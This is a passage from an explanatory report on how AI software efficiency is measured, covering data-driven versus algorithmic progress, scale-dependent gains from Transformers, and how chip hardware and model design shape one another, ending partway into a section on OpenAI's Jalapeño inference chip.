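If software efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold between OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Better training data may account for most of the improvement. Every method described so far counts gains from better data as software progress, though many people call the result "algorithmic progress".

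*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train models on largely unprocessed web pages. Now they filter their data heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic data, which is text written by other models. They also spend a great deal on data, and the data company Surge AI reached more than $1 billion in revenue. Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to matter more, and mentions advances in reinforcement learning, a new form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another) from DeepSeek, and Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training).

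*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures the effects of data and model design separately. Patel and Han trained small language models using different combinations of seven published designs and seven public datasets, covering 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one helped as much as using 12 times more compute, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 one was equivalent to 3.7 times more.

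Multiplying these gains suggests a total of about 44 times. But when the authors changed both together, software efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over six years. The gains from data and design therefore overlap when measured in compute, and combining separate estimates would overstate the total. The authors found that the two effects were roughly additive in benchmark scores, but this need not mean that the compute savings multiply.

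Careful data selection may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large one can absorb far more, and strict filtering may leave it too little to learn from. Research cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* found that filtering helps when compute is low, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also point out that much work on model design has aimed to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit their test could not measure. On that view, better designs made more compute usable, so part of what looks like hardware's contribution depended on software.

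Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", complicates the accounting further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% as much compute to train. Researchers usually count only the student's compute, so this looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in software efficiency. If they added the teacher's compute, the student's total would be slightly higher than the teacher's. A developer that already has a teacher does save compute, but distillation does not by itself let that developer build a better model than the teacher with the same compute.

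Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main calculation. Including them lowered the estimate only from about 6 times a year to about 5. However, developers rarely disclose distillation, so some models in the main calculation may have been partly distilled too. Ho is not yet convinced that data explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distillation and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

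### When the gain depends on the amount of compute

The other explanation is that a few improvements become more valuable as compute grows. Researchers usually measure pre-training by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Some loss always remains, because text is never fully predictable. The part that developers can remove tends to fall as a power of training compute *C*. Suppose it follows these two curves:

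**old method: loss = a × C^(−α)**

**new method: loss = b × C^(−β)**

A developer who uses compute *C* with the new method gets a loss of b × C^(−β). To reach the same loss with the old method, the developer would need a larger amount of compute, C_old, such that a × C_old^(−α) = b × C^(−β). Solving for C_old and dividing by *C* gives the compute-equivalent gain:

**gain = (a ÷ b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)**

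If the two exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. The new method might always halve the compute needed, for example. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute.

Published results for two types of neural network show how large this effect could be. The older type, long short-term memory (LSTM), reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it after 2017, processes a whole passage at once. According to the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶. The gain therefore grew by a factor of 4.1 while compute grew by a factor of 30, so:

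**β/α − 1 = log 4.1 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.42**

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.42, or about 2.6. If this pattern held for all eight tenfold increases from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, the gain at 10²³ would be about 14,000. The paper's total was higher, at 21,400, partly because it included a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which pass each piece of text through only part of the network.

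### Retraining old and new designs

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, who wrote that paper, wanted to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a model at a time. For each change, they measured how much compute a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights needed to reach a fixed loss.

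| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05 |

None of these factors reached 2, and their combined effect was smaller than their product. Undoing four improvements at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55 but reduced it by only 1.33. Going from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7. The paper suggests that the parts of a design suit one another, much as an old engine might run worse in a modern car than in its original one. Swapping one part at a time would therefore exaggerate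 what each part contributes.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at sizes from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 29 million. The reducible part of the loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. A Transformer without the later refinements had almost the same exponent as a modern one. The advantage that grew with scale therefore came from the move to Transformers, while the later refinements saved roughly the same proportion at every size tested.

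The effect of changing how developers divide their compute also varied with scale. Developers can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow equally, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. Later work traced the 2020 advice partly to experiments on models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what developers would have lost by following that advice. The two rules' recommendations get closer as compute rises, then move apart, and by 2023 the Chinchilla rule gave a 3.7-fold advantage. This estimate assumes that developers followed the first rule and then the second, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

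A revised version of the paper, from 2026, gives lower totals than the first.

| Compute-equivalent gain | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, smallest scale compared | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, larger scale | 26 | 29 |
| LSTM to Transformer at 2017 compute (extrapolated) | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to early Transformer at 2023 compute (extrapolated) | 725 | 352 |
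| Kaplan to Chinchilla at 2023 compute | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| All other improvements | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| **Total at 2023 compute** | **6,930** | **3,360** |
| Average growth a year, 2012–2023 | 2.2× | 2.1× |

In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes account for almost nine-tenths of the total, counted in doublings. Halving the total barely affects the yearly rate, because it removes only one doubling over eleven years. The 21,400 figure comes from the first version and follows the growth of training compute to 2025. It is probably also too high, since the revision halved the comparable figure for 2023.

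Forethought, a research organisation, used the first version of the paper to show how much of the gain depended on growing compute. If developers had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have produced a gain of only 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. From 2017 to 2025, that is one doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-off switch to Transformers. The figure of 155 is uncertain, because the first version also mentions a gain of only 20-fold at the same scale.

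### Why there is no single share for software

Suppose a developer begins with an LSTM at 10¹⁸ FLOP and ends with a Transformer at 10²³. By the formula above, the Transformer's advantage is a factor of 112 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 14,000 at 10²³. Total progress is a factor of about 1.4 billion, measured by the compute an LSTM would have needed. Software's share of that progress depends on whether the developer switches to the Transformer before or after increasing compute.

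| Order of changes | Credit to software | Credit to compute | Software's share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the Transformer, then add compute | 112 | 12 million | 22% |
| Add compute, then switch to the Transformer | 14,000 | 100,000 | 45% |

The developer ends up with the same model in both cases. No measurement could show which share is correct, because much of the progress required both the new design and the extra compute.

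The choice of reference method causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that uses the same Transformer design every year with growing amounts of compute. Its software efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. An analyst could therefore measure steady software progress in years when nobody invented anything, so past growth measured this way does not show that developers will keep finding better methods.

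Scale dependence also means that developers benefit unequally. The same published designs may make training thousands of times more efficient for a developer with a very large computing budget, but less than a hundred times more efficient for a small laboratory. Researchers with little compute might also discard an improvement that helps mainly at large scale, because it can look unimpressive in a small-scale test. However, Forethought argues that such improvements become hard to miss once compute has grown, since even a badly built Transformer would now easily outperform an LSTM.

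### Tests with nanoGPT

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues looked for both kinds of improvement. They used nanoGPT, a compact public program for training models like GPT-2, to train models with about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each. They measured how many steps each variant needed to match the standard model. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

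| Technique | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals within a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

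The paper had classified the first two techniques and FlashAttention as independent of compute, and the two changes to attention as dependent on it. The last two rows fit that prediction, but the first three fit less well. Their gains all stayed above 1, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, these improvements would depend on scale too, but they would help less as models grew, not more.

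Two model sizes are too few to establish either trend, and the published results contain an inconsistency. At the larger size, both changes to attention gave a lower final loss than the standard model did, so by the paper's definition they should have gains above 1.

The paper also uses earlier research on larger models to estimate gains, and its figures differ from MIT's. It puts the gain from mixture of experts at 7 to 11 times, while Gundlach and colleagues use 2 times at every scale. Of two other studies that Forethought cites, one found a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 times at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grows with compute. If those studies are right, the MIT paper understates how much of past progress depended on scale.

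### Objections to the scale-dependent account

The main weakness of the MIT results is that they extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The Transformers used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, but the first version extended the curves to about 10²³, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest Transformer and more than six beyond the largest LSTM. Over that range, small changes in slope greatly change the result. The exponents in the revised version imply that the gain grows by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of the 2.6 calculated above. Over eight tenfold increases, that difference reduces the result by about 40%. One sensitivity check in the revised paper gives a total between 485 and 35,860, and another gives a total between 17 and 2,160,000.

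The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at scale but have published very little about training LSTMs at scale. Gundlach and colleagues lacked the resources to search for the best settings at every size. With better settings, LSTMs might improve faster as they grow, which would shrink the gap between the exponents.

Evidence from 2017 gives some support to part of the extrapolation. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, compared it with other systems on translation, using roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from those results that the Transformer was 20 to 50 times as efficient. The 2024 study put the gain at 60 times. The MIT curves give 77 times at 2017 compute levels, which is higher than both but of the same order. Nobody has checked the rest of the extrapolation by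 training an LSTM at close to the scale of a current frontier model.

There is also little evidence on whether the gains from post-training depend on scale. Reinforcement learning works badly or not at all on very small models, because it can only reward a model that already succeeds some of the time. Forethought thinks its benefits probably grow with compute. The MIT group measured how the gains from pre-training change with compute, but no study has done this for post-training. Such a study would be difficult, because the result would also depend on all the earlier training.

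The MIT experiments did not test the effect of better data either. They measured loss on a fixed collection of text, so they cannot show how much a better collection would improve a model's performance on real tasks. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Patel and Han, who varied the data and measured benchmark scores. Neither study shows how the benefits of better data change at frontier scale.

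The scale-dependent account fits recent progress least well. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, although compute has grown quickly over the longer term. An improvement that becomes more valuable with scale gives no extra benefit when scale stays the same. Ho thinks better data more likely caused that year's gains, and that data and scale both contributed to earlier ones. But Ho is not sure that either explanation fully accounts for the measured rates.

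## How does hardware shape the software that succeeds?

A method's value can depend on the kind of chip that runs it, as well as on the amount of compute. AI chips do some kinds of arithmetic hundreds of times faster than others, and they fetch data slowly compared with how fast they calculate. A method that needs fewer operations can therefore take longer to run than one that needs more. Researchers tend to adopt methods that run well on the chips they have, so past software progress partly reflects the hardware that was available.

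### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An early example is the analytical engine, a programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because it was hard to make the parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later, when they had electronic components that could make them work.

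The best-known case is neural networks. In 1963 researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with deep networks to recognise images. Yet most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. Training them mostly involves multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and the general-purpose processors of the time did too few calculations at once. GPUs, developed for graphics, could do far more, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

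Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules. People working on neural networks mostly had to write their own low-level code.

Hooker worries that specialised chips now make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. One example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotation and the arrangement of parts better than standard networks. They run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on GPUs, because several of their steps are not matrix multiplications.

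### Was the losing idea better?

Capsule networks run slowly on GPUs, but that does not show they would outperform other models on a chip designed for them. To show that a neglected idea was better, and not just unlucky, researchers would need to find that it gives better results for the same number of operations, with equal tuning, and that the advantage lasts as models grow. They would also need a credible estimate that a chip of similar cost and power could run those operations quickly.

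Neural networks come close to passing this test, because their core ideas changed much less between 1989 and 2012 than the hardware did. But researchers also gained far larger sets of labelled images over that period, so GPUs were not the only cause of their success. The example also suffers from selection bias. People remember neural networks as unlucky because they eventually succeeded, and there is no comparable record of ideas that never got suitable hardware or that would have failed even with it.

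Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing for the blog Computer Architecture Today, set out the main reply to Hooker. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that methods making the best use of growing compute eventually win. On this view, deep learning "won fair and square", and fitting the hardware is part of what makes a method good. Concentrating on one kind of chip may even speed up progress, since everyone benefits from each improvement. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg still fear a monoculture, in which nobody uses a different kind of hardware because no software supports it, and nobody writes that software because the hardware has no users.

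Some kinds of fit between software and hardware depend less on a chip's particular design than others. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations on 2*n*² input numbers, so a chip can use each number *n* times once it has fetched it. Fetching data takes a lot of energy on any chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to read 64 bits from off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. The figures are for an older manufacturing process, but a gap that large would favour methods that reuse data whatever the chip's design. Manufacturers could change other features, such as which number formats a chip supports, in the next generation.

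### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates whether a chip's arithmetic or its memory limits a program:

**attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from or write to memory each second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the program does for each byte it moves. On a chart of attainable speed against operations per byte, the line slopes upward while memory bandwidth limits speed, then turns flat when the chip's peak speed becomes the limit. The two limits are equal when operations per byte equals peak speed divided by bandwidth.

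Nvidia rates its H100, a chip released in 2022, at about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight AI chips, uses Nvidia's figure of 3.35 trillion bytes a second for the H100's memory bandwidth. A program therefore needs to do about 300 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

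Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token the chip has to read all the weights in use, and it does about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so this is one operation per byte:

**min(1,000 trillion, 3.35 trillion × 1) = 3.35 trillion operations a second**

This is about 0.3% of the chip's peak speed. Doubling the peak speed would make no difference.

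Serving many users at once is more efficient, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each conversation needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model does not have to recalculate them. The chip has to read this cache again for every new token. For a model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 17.2 gigabytes (GB) at 128,000 tokens, slightly more than the weights. The table applies the bandwidth limit to a single conversation on an H100.

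| | Data read per token | Minimum time per token | Maximum tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, very short conversation | 16 GB | 4.8 ms | 210 |
| 16-bit weights, 128,000-token conversation | 33.2 GB | 9.9 ms | 100 |
| 8-bit weights, very short conversation | 8 GB | 2.4 ms | 420 |

When a model reads a user's prompt, by contrast, it can process all the tokens together, using each weight many times, so arithmetic is usually the limit. One chip may therefore be best for reading long documents and another for writing long answers.

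### Lower-precision numbers

Software can adapt to slow memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, as the last row of the table shows. If each weight takes half as many bits, the chip can read twice as many weights per second. Many chips also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. However, rounding errors can build up and make the model worse.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach in training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hardware influenced the design. According to the paper, no earlier openly available large model had used 8-bit numbers in training. The chip's matrix units added up results with limited precision. DeepSeek reduced rounding errors by giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that very large values in one group did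 not reduce the precision of other groups. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, accuracy fell by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

DeepSeek also invented an 8-bit format called LogFMT, which spaces numbers evenly on a logarithmic scale. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, it was more accurate than the two standard 8-bit formats. But DeepSeek did not use it, because the chips calculate logarithms and exponentials slowly, and converting numbers while sending them between chips could add 50% to 100% to the overhead. This is better evidence of a hardware lottery than most historical cases, because LogFMT was more accurate than the alternatives at equal size and fell short only on speed. The evidence is still incomplete, since nobody has shown what a chip with fast LogFMT conversion would cost.

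DeepSeek's next major model stores most of its weights in 4 bits. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), current chips multiply these 4-bit weights by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, but future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a smaller version of the model on older AMD chips that have no 4-bit matrix units. The software has to unpack the weights as it runs, and this uses up part of the time saved by reading less data.

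### Attention with less memory traffic

Attention compares each token with the others, so the table of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For years researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Many of these methods needed fewer operations but ran no faster, because moving data took most of the time.

In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) kept the calculation exact but changed the order of the steps. Standard software wrote the whole table to the GPU's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the much faster memory on the chip, and keeps running totals so the final answer is the same. In training, it recalculates some values instead of storing them. The team measured both versions on a GPT-2 model running on an Nvidia A100.

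| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but finished 5.7 times faster. Its advantage depends on the chip, however. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the best block sizes differ between GPU generations, and that the third version's gains from 8-bit arithmetic are unavailable on Nvidia's Ampere chips, such as the A100, and on earlier ones.

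New chips can also create new bottlenecks. Nvidia's B200 does 16-bit matrix multiplication about twice as fast as the H100, but its units for calculating exponentials, which attention also needs, are no faster per clock cycle. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for one typical block, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles on a B200. On an H100 the multiplications would have taken 2,048, so the exponentials were a smaller concern. The paper's program calculates some exponentials by a polynomial approximation on other parts of the chip. It runs up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library and reaches 71% of the chip's peak speed. Nvidia has since doubled the speed of the exponential units in the B300, so some of this work may matter less on newer chips.

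### Mixture-of-experts models and network limits

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for each token. But DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over many chips, so tokens have to travel between them.

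Network speed was a particular problem for DeepSeek. It used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules by cutting the connections between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 GB a second. Connections between servers had roughly a quarter of the usable speed of those within a server. Each token goes to eight of the 256 specialised experts, which could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek therefore split the experts into eight groups, one per server, and sent each token to at most four servers, which halved the worst-case traffic between them. A token going to several experts on one server crosses the slow network once and is then distributed over the faster internal connections.

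DeepSeek-V4 drops the limit, which was a response to DeepSeek's network. The model also uses software that splits the experts into small batches, so that chips can calculate with one batch while data for the next arrives. DeepSeek reports that models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this overlap as they do with good software that lacks it, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how far the network limits the speed of the finished model. If sending data were the only delay, DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user over a network that carries 50 GB a second, and about 1,200 with the 900 GB a second available inside Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system. Real systems are slower, but the network could still determine whether the model is fast enough for some uses.

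### Smaller key-value caches

Developers have repeatedly changed attention to shrink the key-value cache. In the original Transformer, each of the parallel attention units, called heads, keeps its own entries. In later designs, groups of heads share entries. DeepSeek-V3 instead compresses the entries of all the heads into one short list of numbers, and learns during training how to do this with little loss. Its 2026 successors compress the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which several layers share a cache, stored mainly as 4-bit numbers.

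| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,000 bytes | 516 GB |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 328,000 bytes | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,000 bytes | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

The last figure covers only the part of the cache that grows with the length of the text, and the first three assume 16-bit numbers. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the cache alone for a million-token conversation with Llama 3.1 405B would fill more than six H100s. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, whose cache is about four times as large. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many weights, so the extra compression could still reduce quality.

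### No chip or model design is best for everything

Golden and colleagues tested AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq, along with the first-generation Gaudi, and found that none was best overall. When generating text for few users with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a Cerebras system took 23% as long per token as an Nvidia H100, and Groq's took 30% as long. Both keep the model's weights in fast memory on the chip. But a Groq chip holds only 0.23 GB, so a large model must be split across hundreds of them. When communication time between chips was included, Groq was no longer among the best options for a model with 70 billion weights. With many users at once, the H100 and several other chips offered better combinations of speed and energy use than Cerebras.

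The study covers running models, not training them, and excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Still, it gives some idea of how much hardware and software each contribute. Turning off the best software optimisations on an H100 made it up to 2.14 times slower, while six months of software updates made no significant difference to Groq's speed. Golden and colleagues conclude that hardware explains most of the gap between the two chips.

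Model designs also have to suit the chip. In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the best small language models for the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. They benchmarked 1,942 designs and trained 170 of them on 10 billion tokens each. They used the trained models to fit a formula that predicts loss from features such as depth and width, and used the roofline model to predict speed. They then combined the two to find the lowest loss achievable at each speed.

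The best designs were all mixture-of-experts models, with fewer but wider layers than usual. The best designs for reading prompts had few experts, while the best for generating text had many. Sun and colleagues then trained one of their designs and a standard one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same data. The two ran equally fast, but the new design had 19.42% lower perplexity (50.88 against 63.14, where lower is better). They conclude that the best designs do not transfer between chips. Their benchmarks used a single platform, so this conclusion depends heavily on the roofline calculation.

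### How software ties developers to a chip

Most AI researchers write programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. If nobody has written a good kernel for an operation, that operation runs slowly or not at all. PyTorch has more than 3,000 operations, and according to Golden and colleagues, Groq and SambaNova each support only a few hundred. Groq's chips lacked PyTorch's standard attention operation.

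These gaps can take a long time to fill. Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half, with repeated compiler problems, to get a Llama model running on nine racks of Groq hardware. Even then, they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. Preparing a model to run on Groq could take 75 minutes, a serious obstacle for a researcher who wants to try dozens of small changes a day. A chip can therefore run a finished, popular model quickly but be almost useless for developing new ones.

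This problem is much older than AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes EPIC, a 1990s processor design that relied on software to find operations the processor could run at the same time. The software was not good enough, programs for existing processors were not compatible with the new design, and EPIC failed commercially.

Even developers who stay with Nvidia have to rewrite their fastest kernels when they move from the H100's generation to Blackwell, because some matrix instructions no longer work, as Zadouri and colleagues point out. Newer tools make this easier. FlashAttention-4 is written in a language based on Python and compiles 20 to 30 times faster than earlier versions in C++. DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in the language TileLang, which takes less effort. If such tools keep improving, or if AI models become good at writing kernels, changing chips will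 become easier.

### What this means for forecasts

Trends in software efficiency reflect methods that suited the chips of their time. A method that needs much less arithmetic may have no effect on the trend until a suitable chip exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method needs a third as many operations as the standard one but reaches only 10% of a current chip's peak speed. The new method would run slower on that chip if the standard one reached more than 30% of peak speed.

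| | Operations needed | Share of peak speed reached | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, current chip | 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| New method, current chip | 1/3 | 10% | 3.3 |
| New method, chip designed for it | 1/3 | 50% | 0.7 |

The new method is slower than the standard one on the current chip, so researchers would probably abandon it. It is three times as fast as the standard method on a chip that suits it and has the same peak speed. Someone extending the old trend would not have predicted this jump. A forecast made in 2000 from the past performance of neural networks would have failed for the same reason. Designing a new chip usually takes years, though, so forecasters may get some warning.

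Changes in how people use models can also revive a method. In 2022, Dao and colleagues observed that approximate attention had not been widely adopted, although some versions became faster than exact attention as texts got longer. DeepSeek-V4, which handles up to a million tokens, now uses sparse attention, a form of approximate attention.

The usual measures of progress can miss software improvements like FlashAttention, which lets a chip finish the same task sooner and so lowers the cost of each operation. Training compute counts arithmetic operations, and FlashAttention slightly increases them, so it appears less efficient by that measure. Price-performance figures based on a chip's peak speed also leave out the gain. Past estimates of software progress may therefore be too low in this respect, although estimates based on cost or running time would include it.

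## How does software shape the hardware that gets designed and bought?

Designers plan chips around the models they expect people to run, and revenue from successful models pays for more chips. Both effects take time. A chip that enters data centres today reflects what its designers believed about AI two or three years earlier.

### From specification to data centre

A chip starts as a specification of the operations it should perform, the number formats it should support, and how much memory and networking it needs. Engineers then describe the circuits in detail in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which states how data moves between registers, the chip's smallest storage units, on each tick of the clock. After checking this code and turning it into a physical layout, they send the design to a factory, a step known as tape-out. The table gives approximate times for a large chip made with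 one of the most advanced manufacturing processes.

| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects choose operations, number formats, memory and connections | 3–9 months |
| RTL and verification | Engineers write the circuit description and check that it behaves correctly | 9–18 months |
| Physical design | Engineers and software place the circuits and wire them together | 6–12 months |
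| Fabrication | A factory builds up the chip layer by layer | 3–5 months |
| Packaging and testing | The manufacturer joins the chip to its memory and discards faulty units | 1–2 months |
| Bring-up and qualification | Engineers run the first chips, look for faults and improve the software | 6–12 months |
| Production and installation | Suppliers build servers and install them in data centres | 3–12 months |

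The stages overlap, so the whole process usually takes two and a half to four years. A serious fault in the first chips can add several months, because the factory has to make new masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and start again. Large chip companies still release new products every year or two, because they work on several generations at once.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, took less time than this. It is designed for inference, or running finished models. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, which turned the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, and Celestica, which contributed the boards and racks. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process. OpenAI says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis also titled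 *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out. Together, these figures imply that design began in early 2025 and tape-out came in about autumn 2025.

Sample Jalapeño chips were running in the laboratory by June 2026, and OpenAI planned to start installing them by the end of the year. The time from tape-out to first use would therefore be about 14 months, longer than the design work that drew most of the attention. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026.

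### Betting on models that do not exist yet

Chip designers have to fix a specification before they know which models the chip will run. For example, the Jalapeño chip taped out a few months before Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. By August, Kimi K2.5 was one of the three models OpenAI was using to show how well the chip worked.

Designers can reduce this risk by making a chip more general, but a general chip gives up some speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general chip runs every model twice as fast as today's hardware. A specialised chip runs models of the current design three times as fast, but runs any other design at half today's speed. If *p* is the chance that the current design is still dominant when people use the chip, the specialised chip's average speed is:

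**3p + 0.5(1 − p)**

This is more than 2 only if *p* is above 60%. If there is a 15% chance each year that a different design takes over, *p* is 61% after three years and 52% after four. Specialising is then just worthwhile for a chip used three years after it is specified, but not for one used four years after. Faster chip design therefore makes specialised chips more likely to be worthwhile. It could also weaken the hardware lottery, because chips suited to unusual methods could be available sooner.

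OpenAI chose a fairly general design for its Jalapeño chip. Shan and colleagues call it a general chip for inference, and reject the common description of it as specialised for OpenAI's own models. Its designers relied on the long-standing fact that arithmetic limits how fast language models read text, while memory bandwidth limits how fast they write it. Jalapeño can keep the key-value cache close to the circuits that use it, and OpenAI says the chip can adapt as the balance between reading and writing changes.

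New models still need new kernels. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that engineers using its coding tool Codex got three models outside the original plan running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. This is an early sign that AI could make it easier to switch chips.

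The bet has succeeded for models that came out soon after the design was final. But all three models in OpenAI's tests are mixture-of-experts Transformers, so they are not a severe test. Nobody knows how well Jalapeño would run a model that worked very differently.

### Jalapeño's measured gains

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how quickly a system serves requests. The company compared the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 for the first model in the table and GB300 for the other two. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures.

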